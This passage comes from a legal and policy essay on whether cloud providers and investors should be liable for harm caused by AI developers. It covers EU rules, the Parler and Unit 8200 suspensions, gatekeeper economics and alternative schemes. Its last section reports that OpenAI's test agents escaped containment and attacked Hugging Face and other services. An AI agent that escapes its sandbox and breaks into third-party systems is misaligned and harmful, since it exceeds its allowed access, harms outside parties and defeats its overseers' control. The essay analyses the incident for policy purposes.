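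The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that many now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products follow in August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. Until the rules apply, victims will find it harder to use a breach of the Act as an easier way to prove a defect.

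### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many seemed likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Germany was among the furthest along. Its parliament first debated a bill on 4 March, and A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives 9 December as the law's planned start date.

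A delay matters because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally has to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier to prove. For example, if a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced an AI system's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

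The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal again in October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctance among national governments and said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues. Socialist and Green members want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

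Síkela's answer is weakest for compute providers and investors. The new directive makes a supplier liable if its own part is defective, but not if it knowingly provides good servers or money to a reckless developer. A victim suing that supplier must prove fault under national law. Mozilla (2025) warns that the withdrawal leaves people and businesses facing different liability rules in 27 countries.

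## When cloud providers cut off a customer

A cloud company can usually cut off a customer without going to court, because its contract lets it suspend the service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took the social network Parler offline in January 2021, and Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025. Neither customer was an AI developer, but both cases show what a compute provider needs before it can use its leverage over one.

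### Amazon and Parler

Parler described itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. It had used AWS since June 2018, and by January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts. AWS said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about posts that encouraged violence and had received slow or inadequate answers.

On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter banned Trump two days later, and users rushed to Parler, which built up a backlog of about 26,000 posts that it admitted "potentially encouraged violence". On 9 January AWS told Parler that Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". AWS suspended Parler's account the following night.

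Parler sued within hours to make AWS restore its service. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler had relied on a clause that gave a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before AWS could end the contract. But AWS didn't have to wait, because the next clause let it end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend the customer, and any breach gave it that right. Parler had promised that its users' posts would follow AWS's acceptable use policy, which banned "abusive" and "otherwise objectionable" content, and it didn't deny that some posts violated the policy.

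Parler also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to remove a competitor. The suspicion is understandable, since AWS had signed a contract in December to start hosting Twitter's main feed, but Rothstein found no evidence that the two companies had acted together. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent posts. Her ruling covered only the emergency request, so Parler could still pursue its claims.

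Parler had told the court that it faced "extinction", but Nayak (2021) reported that it was back online in February with help from SkySilk, a hosting company in Los Angeles. The move was difficult. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*, Parler's chief executive said that the site had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering and that the suspension had deterred other suppliers. Google and Apple had also removed Parler from their app stores, so AWS did not cause all of its problems.

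In March Parler sued again under state law, arguing that 30 days to fix the breach or find another host would have saved it millions of dollars (Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state*). Rothstein later sent the case back to county court, according to The Chronicle. Parler went offline again in April 2023, when a media company bought it. Fortune's *Donald Trump-loving social site Parler, offline since April, plans a ‘powerful resurgence’* (2023) reported that its next owners planned to relaunch it on a private cloud, without AWS.

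### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked documents suggesting that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

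Microsoft and the reporters disagree about what the company knew. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily to build it a separate area within Azure. The unit reportedly told Microsoft it wanted to move up to 70% of its data there, including secret material. One source said Microsoft's executives in Israel had heard the data was audio, and added, "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known about the surveillance. Both accounts could be partly true if staff in Israel guessed what the recordings were and nobody told headquarters.

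In May 2025, after a first investigation in which it interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, that review missed the problem partly because "those who knew most told the least".

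After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again, without opening any of the customer's files. The investigators used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer pays for, where the storage is, and what the customer told Microsoft's staff about it. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the use of Dutch storage and AI services. Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian in a memo to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept the company from seeing.

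On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. The ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer and continued to provide cybersecurity.

Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the reporters' questions about this. Microsoft's decision may therefore have changed where Israel kept the recordings without ending the surveillance.

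### What the standard contracts allow

AWS last updated its standard customer agreement in June 2026 (AWS). The current suspension clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, still lets AWS suspend a customer immediately on notice. A customer's breach now has to be "material", a word that wasn't in the clause Rothstein quoted in 2021. But AWS can also suspend a customer whose use of the service "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability". A court ruling that made compute providers liable for their customers' models would therefore make it easier for AWS to suspend those customers.

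Acceptable use policies give providers another reason to cut off a customer. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its cloud or AI services to harm people, and require customers to have safeguards such as human oversight. In October 2026 Google extended its restrictions to customers' use of AI agents, including a ban on using them for high-risk activities (ConductAtlas).

The contracts also determine who pays for legal claims. According to ConductAtlas, an AWS customer must cover claims that third parties bring over how the customer or its users use the service. Google requires much the same for claims arising from a customer's application or data. This kind of promise, called an indemnity, lets a compute provider pass the cost of a victim's claim on to the developer, but it is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

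Both companies also cap what they owe their customers. Google caps its liability for cloud services at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If Google wrongly suspended a start-up that paid it $10 million a year, and the start-up lost $50 million in sales, the start-up could recover at most $10 million under that cap. A provider therefore risks fairly little in damages by suspending a customer too quickly. The cap doesn't limit claims by injured strangers, because they haven't signed the contract.

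Large customers can negotiate different terms. Google Cloud (2026) says in its standard terms that some customers sign a separate version. Israel did so in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract shared by Google and Amazon. The Intercept (2024) found that Google and the Israeli government jointly drafted an "adjusted" policy that replaced Google's general terms. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the contract bars both companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If Unit 8200 moved its recordings to AWS under that contract, Amazon may have no right to do what Microsoft did.

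An AI developer that spends billions of dollars on computing could ask for similar protection. To keep its leverage, a provider would have to insist on a safety exception before signing.

### Cutting off an AI developer

A compute provider can use its leverage only if it has information about the harm and a contractual right to act, is willing to lose the revenue, and supplies a customer that can't easily go elsewhere.

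A cloud provider may find it easier to get information about a chatbot than about an intelligence archive. AWS could read Parler's public posts, while Microsoft depended on leaks to learn about the recordings. A provider normally cannot inspect a developer's model or training data, but it can test a public chatbot as any user could, for example by checking how it responds to messages like those a suicidal teenager might send. It would have much less information before the release, when stopping the model would do the most good.

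Losing the revenue is a bigger obstacle. In 2023 Microsoft expected its work with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. In January 2026 it told investors that it had about $625 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come, about 45% of it (roughly $281 billion) from OpenAI. Oracle may depend on OpenAI even more. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, which had just announced contracted revenue of $455 billion.

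A provider that suspended OpenAI might not lose all of this money, because it could rent many of the chips to somebody else, particularly while chips are scarce. But it may have built entire data centres for one developer, and another customer might want them only at a lower price. A provider that also owns shares in the developer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, would lose money on those too.

Microsoft was also under pressure to give up the Unit 8200 work. Its employees protested, 60 investors demanded a review of how it monitored customers, and storing the data in Europe exposed it to European law. IHRB calls that exposure a material risk that alarmed the company. A provider is more likely to give up revenue when keeping the customer could also cost it money.

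Switching providers is harder for a large developer than it was for Unit 8200. A developer that needs 100,000 advanced chips may not find them elsewhere for months, whereas one that needs 500 can probably rent them quickly. Large developers have reduced this risk by using several suppliers. Anthropic rents from both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI is no longer tied to Microsoft, so a suspension by one company would hurt either developer without necessarily stopping it. A developer with its own data centres is even less exposed. xAI built its own in Memphis, so no cloud provider could have switched off the computers there when its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026.

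It is unclear whether any compute provider or investor has ever forced a large developer to add a safety measure or delay a release. A supplier would have good reasons to make such a demand privately, because a public one could damage its own investment or give victims evidence that it knew of a danger. The Unit 8200 case is a partial precedent, since Microsoft withdrew its AI services from a user over human rights. But that did not require Microsoft to stop another company from developing or selling a model.

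A provider could refuse to deliver the next batch of chips until a developer finished a particular safety test, instead of suspending its account. This would cost the provider less than ending the contract, and the developer's existing customers would keep their service. The provider would need to write the test into the contract, or wait until the developer asked for more computing than it had already bought.

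### The case against private cut-offs

Parler lost its servers less than two days after AWS announced the suspension, and no independent body heard its side first. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, includes an argument between its two authors about whether that was fair. Venkat Balasubramani says the result under the contract "felt unfair". He doubts that AWS treats all its customers alike, since platforms often leave up obvious violations of their policies. He thinks current events and public relations clearly influenced the decision.

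Goldman replies that AWS faced its own legal and reputational risks once it knew what Parler's users were posting, and that Parler chose to rely on a single supplier. The first point is persuasive because a company should not have to keep helping with what it reasonably believes is violence. The second is weaker for AI because only a few companies can supply enough chips to train the largest models.

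Goldman also recalls an incident that supports the complaint about uneven enforcement. About 20 years earlier, AT&T secretly agreed to ignore a spammer's policy violations in return for the spammer's business. It took the spammer offline only when the agreement became public.

Commercial motives for cutting off a customer are a particular worry with AI, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with their customers' models. A provider could cut off a rival's chatbot as unsafe while keeping its own equally unsafe chatbot running. Competition law is the obvious remedy, but Amazon's brief in the Parler case suggested that Section 230 might block some competition claims. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* calls this argument "disturbing" and notes that Judge Rothstein did not rule on it.

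Politicians might also press a provider to cut off a developer whose chatbot they dislike. As Rothstein pointed out, the First Amendment restrains the government but not AWS. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf, but a developer would have trouble proving what an official had said in a private call.

Others think cloud companies are too slow to act. The digital rights group EFF wants Google and Amazon to restrict or suspend services under Project Nimbus when there is a credible risk of serious harm to human rights, even without definitive proof. A provider that waits for proof may not act until there is a leak, as happened with Microsoft. But "credible risk" is a loose standard, and a provider that competes with its customer could misuse it unless someone independent can review the decision afterwards.

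Microsoft treated Unit 8200 more fairly in some respects than Amazon treated Parler. It hired outside lawyers, heard from the customer and disabled only certain services, but it acted slowly enough for the unit to move its data first. An AI developer could not move a training run on 30,000 chips nearly as easily, so a provider could give it a few weeks to respond during training. A finished model is much easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. The developer could copy that to another company's servers within hours, so if the model were already helping people make weapons, the provider would have to suspend it first and hear from the developer afterwards.

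## Would making suppliers liable reduce harm?

A compute provider loses fees if it suspends a dangerous customer, and it usually owes nothing for the customer's harm if it doesn't. Making it pay for that harm would give it a financial reason to act. The economic argument is that some developers could not pay for all the harm they might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to make them careful. Their suppliers have more money and can detect or prevent some of the harm. If suppliers had to pay what developers could not, the argument goes, they would check their customers, and the checks would cost less than the harm they prevented.

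### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages it may owe. In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company spends too little on preventing accidents. A company with $200 million in assets loses the same $200 million whether it causes $300 million of harm or $2 billion, so it has too little reason to avoid the larger accident. It also takes on too much risky business, because other people bear part of the cost. And it buys too little insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise absorb.

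Character Technologies may be an example, since its bankruptcy sales would raise only about $52 million for all its creditors. The largest developers could pay far more, but not for everything. In November 2026 Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four advocacy groups filed against leading developers. Companies list worst cases in such filings partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits. Still, a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, which is more than any company has.

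Microsoft and Amazon would also be unable to pay damages for harm on that scale. A supplier's wealth matters only when the damages are more than the developer can pay but within what the supplier can. That range of damages is wide when the developer is a start-up and much narrower when it is the size of OpenAI.

### When a gatekeeper should pay

The law professor Reinier Kraakman published "Gatekeepers" in the same year as Shavell's article. A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent another's wrong by withholding a service, such as an accountant who refuses to approve a company's false accounts. Kraakman gave four conditions under which making gatekeepers liable should work:

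1. Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter them enough.
2. The gatekeeper does not already have enough reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the wrong, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers.
4. A legal rule can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost.

Judgment-proof developers meet the first condition, and the revenue at stake suggests that many compute providers meet the second. Reliable prevention is harder to achieve. An investor can refuse to put in more money, but others may still invest. A chip maker can withhold only future chips. Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who turn people away at the door, and others to chaperones, who stay and watch. A chip maker can only be a bouncer, but a compute provider can be both. This makes the compute provider the best candidate for this kind of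 liability, although it can do nothing about a developer that has its own data centres.

### A provider with 100 customers

Whether the checks are worth their cost depends on the numbers. In a hypothetical case, a compute provider has 100 customers and earns a margin of $100,000 a year on each, or $10 million in total. Ninety-nine are harmless. The other has $200 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. It could remove that risk by spending $5 million a year.

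The expected harm is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year, so the $5 million precaution would be worth buying. But the customer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $2 million, and it is $3 million better off taking the risk. It would pay for the precaution if it had more than $500 million to lose.

Now suppose the provider is liable for the $1.8 billion that the customer cannot pay. Its expected cost is $18 million a year, more than it earns from all 100 customers. It can avoid that cost by checking all of them and dropping the dangerous one.

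| Situation (all figures in $ million a year) | Margin | Cost of checks | Expected liability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider not liable, no checks | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Liable, no checks | 10.0 | 0 | 18.0 | −8.0 |
| Liable, perfect checks at $0.05 million each | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Liable, perfect checks at $0.15 million each | 9.9 | 15.0 | 0 | −5.1 |
| Liable, imperfect checks at $0.05 million each | 9.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

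At $0.05 million each, perfect checks save more than they cost. The provider could do slightly better by keeping the dangerous customer and requiring it to spend the $5 million on the precaution. The checks and the precaution would then cost a total of $10 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm.

If each check costs $0.15 million, the provider loses money whether it checks or not, so it leaves the market and 99 harmless customers lose their supplier. Even if it stayed, society would gain nothing, because the $15 million of checks and the $5 million precaution would together cost as much as the expected harm.

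### Higher prices and imperfect checks

The provider can stay in business if it can raise its prices. If each check costs $150,000, it would break even by charging each remaining customer about $52,000 more a year. Without checks it would need to charge $80,000 more, so it would still choose to check. Either amount would add less than 1% to the bill of a developer that rents $10 million of computing a year.

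Higher prices also give the dangerous customer a reason to take the precaution. If one provider checks its customers and another doesn't, those who fail the checks will go to the second, which must then charge more. A provider left with only the dangerous customer would have to charge it an extra $18 million. The customer would rather spend $5 million on the precaution, if it could prove it had taken it. But this works only if competing providers have the same liability. A provider abroad that isn't liable can keep its old prices and take the customer that the others refused.

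Real checks also make mistakes. In the last row of the table, they catch the dangerous customer 80% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, and the provider refuses everyone flagged. The provider still has a 20% chance of keeping the dangerous customer, which leaves $3.6 million of expected liability and a profit of only $0.8 million. If the checks caught the dangerous customer less than about 75% of the time, the provider would lose money.

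These checks would cut off about five harmless customers, and the provider has little reason to care, because turning away a harmless customer costs it $0.1 million while keeping the dangerous one costs it $18 million. It is therefore financially better off refusing anyone who seems to have more than about a 1 in 180 chance of being dangerous. A start-up that loses its servers may lose far more than $0.1 million, but the standard contract limits how much of that the provider has to repay.

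A refused customer can also try elsewhere. If three providers each have an 80% chance of catching a dangerous customer, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one will accept that customer. Providers could reduce that chance by sharing what they find, where competition law allows.

Providers may not be able to pay either. If the provider runs this business through a subsidiary with $300 million, the subsidiary's expected liability is $3 million, so it would save money by skipping the $5 million of checks. Supplier liability would then move the judgment-proof problem from the customer to the provider. To prevent this, a legislature would have to require providers to hold enough money or insurance.

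The example also assumes that managers treat a 1% chance of losing $1.8 billion like a bill for $18 million. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay sceptical of relying on lawsuits, argues that managers tend to put such extreme losses out of mind, so liability only weakly encourages them to prevent disasters. If that is true of developers, it is probably true of their suppliers. But a large supplier might find the risk harder to ignore, because a provider with 5,000 customers, 50 of them dangerous, should expect a disaster about every two years.

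### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Liability could lead compute providers to monitor their customers less, because monitoring creates evidence against the provider. In 1994 the law professor Jennifer Arlen described the same problem within companies, where an employer that investigates its own staff may uncover crimes for which it is then liable.

Two early internet cases left a service that screened its users' posts worse off than one that did not review content. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the contents and had no reason to know about them. Four years later a New York state court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its users' posts. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly to reverse the Prodigy decision.

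Suppose the provider in the example is liable only if it actually knew that the customer was dangerous. If it never checks, it keeps its $10 million profit. Perfect checks at $0.05 million each would cut that to $4.9 million, so it doesn't check. But if the provider must pay whether it knew or not, it checks, because it can't avoid liability by staying ignorant. Negligence law can have the same effect if it holds the provider to what it should have known. So the objection is strong against aiding-and-abetting liability, which requires actual knowledge, but weak against rules that don't.

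A supplier can also try to avoid having control, since control counted against Google in *Garcia*. A cautious compute provider might let customers hold the only encryption keys, and a cautious investor might stay off a developer's safety board. Customers have good reasons to want encryption, so a court could not easily tell whether a provider offered it to protect privacy or to avoid lawsuits.

However, suppliers can't avoid all knowledge of their customers. They need billing records, and export controls now require data centres to investigate the owners of some customers. A supplier could most easily stop collecting information it gathers only for safety, such as the results of testing a customer's chatbot.

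### Other rules that could do the job

**A safe harbour** would protect a provider that monitored its customers in good faith and to a set standard. The provider would not have to pay for dangers it missed, and victims could not use its monitoring records to prove that it knew of the danger. US federal law similarly protects banks from being sued by customers for reporting suspicious transactions. With a safe harbour, the provider with imperfect checks would earn $4.4 million instead of $0.8 million. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $4 million, provided that refused customers didn't find another supplier. But if a disaster happened, the victims would collect at most $200 million of their $2 billion in losses.

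A safe harbour attracts only companies that would otherwise be liable, as Justice Sotomayor pointed out in *Cox*. Compute providers already have little liability for their customers' models, so Congress would have to create some before a safe harbour could influence them. The safe harbour would also need a demanding standard, or providers would do the minimum and still receive immunity.

**A duty to act on notice** would require a provider to act only after somebody sent it specific evidence about a named customer. The burden would be small, and a provider would gain nothing by avoiding knowledge, since anyone could send it a notice. The duty would be useful against a fraudster whose victims have already been to the police, but not against a first disaster that nobody saw coming. Competitors might send false notices, so the law would need a penalty for those and a quick way for the customer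 to reply.

**Compulsory insurance** would require large customers to buy cover before renting computing power, and the provider would only have to ask for the certificate. If the insurer could tell which customer was dangerous, it would charge that customer at least $20 million a year, and the customer would spend the $5 million on precautions instead. If it could not, it would charge all 100 customers $0.2 million each, and the dangerous one would have no reason to change. Shavell also noted that insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe that care. An insurer would have as much trouble as a compute provider identifying the dangerous customer, but it would be less likely to own shares in that customer or compete with it.

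For catastrophes too large for insurers, Hyperdimensional suggests a collective scheme like the one for American nuclear power. Plant operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute. The total available is roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any costs beyond that.

**Liability for the developer alone** puts responsibility on the company that can change the model. Most international nuclear liability treaties similarly make the operator of a plant exclusively liable to victims, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and require the operator to be insured. This avoids the cost of insuring every supplier separately against the same accident.

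Because of the indemnities in cloud contracts, making suppliers liable would matter mainly when the developer is bankrupt. A legislature could therefore limit the supplier's liability to what the developer failed to pay, as in the example.

Another way to deal with judgment-proof developers is to penalise them before a disaster, while they still have money. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and also supports compulsory insurance. To set these damages, courts would have to estimate how bad an accident might have been, which would be difficult and contentious.

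*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report on AI agents, offers no-fault compensation as another alternative. A fund would pay victims quickly without anyone having to prove who was to blame. This would help people injured by a bankrupt developer, but it would make developers more careful only if the riskier ones paid more into the fund.

Hyperdimensional prefers to let AI companies and their customers divide the risk by contract, in exchange for protection from lawsuits. The essay notes that cloud companies already promise to cover some legal costs for low-risk uses. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but a reader objected in the comments that an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. The parties negotiating would have little reason to offer bystanders much compensation unless the law set a minimum.

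### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, with some of the usual safeguards removed. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks.

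The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) makes a similar allegation in its own suit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI allegedly took a compromised system offline on 5 July, then resumed the tests two days later. If these claims are right, OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack before its suppliers could have known about the danger.

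A company renting computers to OpenAI would have seen a familiar customer running a large workload, and would have learned nothing new from identity checks. It also could not have known that the agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet unless OpenAI had said so. But a contract could require a developer to identify the machines it uses for dangerous tests, and the compute provider could then block outside connections from those machines or raise an alarm if it detected any. The provider would not need to read the customer's files, and this arrangement might have exposed the problem in May.

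Another cloud company, Modal, was involved even though it had sold OpenAI nothing for the tests. One of Modal's customers had left a testing environment open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer said Modal's own platform was not compromised (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Modal could have known its customer's name, address and directors without learning that a stranger's software was using the account.

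Modal might have found the open environment by scanning its customers' settings, and it could have closed the account if somebody had warned it in time. Closing the account might not have ended the attack. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had broken into four accounts at four services. To stop such an attack, suppliers in Modal's position would need to act together within hours, using information that none of them had.

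An investor would have been even less able to stop the attack while it was happening, since OpenAI did not know about it. Microsoft's safety board with OpenAI was set up to review models before release, and these models were still in testing. An investor could have asked earlier how OpenAI contained its tests and made its next payment depend on a good answer. Investors have more reason to ask now that OpenAI has told California it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A supplier that signs a new contract after that disclosure would struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

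The break-in does not fit the judgment-proof argument well either. OpenAI could probably have paid for the damage, but by early October Hugging Face had not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for that. Making a richer supplier liable does not help if the obvious victim does not want to sue.

LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages, and it named only two defendants, OpenAI's business and the foundation behind it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not obviously cover a company that only rents out chips, though a claimant might argue that running a model counts as using it.

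In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over various alleged harms and cited the break-in. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

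California named the same two OpenAI organisations as LASST, along with 100 unidentified defendants whom it groups under the name "OpenAI". The advocacy groups that quoted Anthropic's filing sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Google also supplies and invests in Anthropic, but the groups sued it as a developer. Neither complaint names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or Modal. The plaintiffs mainly want to change how developers behave, which doesn't require suing a rich supplier. A hospital trying to recover a billion-dollar loss from a bankrupt developer would have much more reason to sue a supplier.
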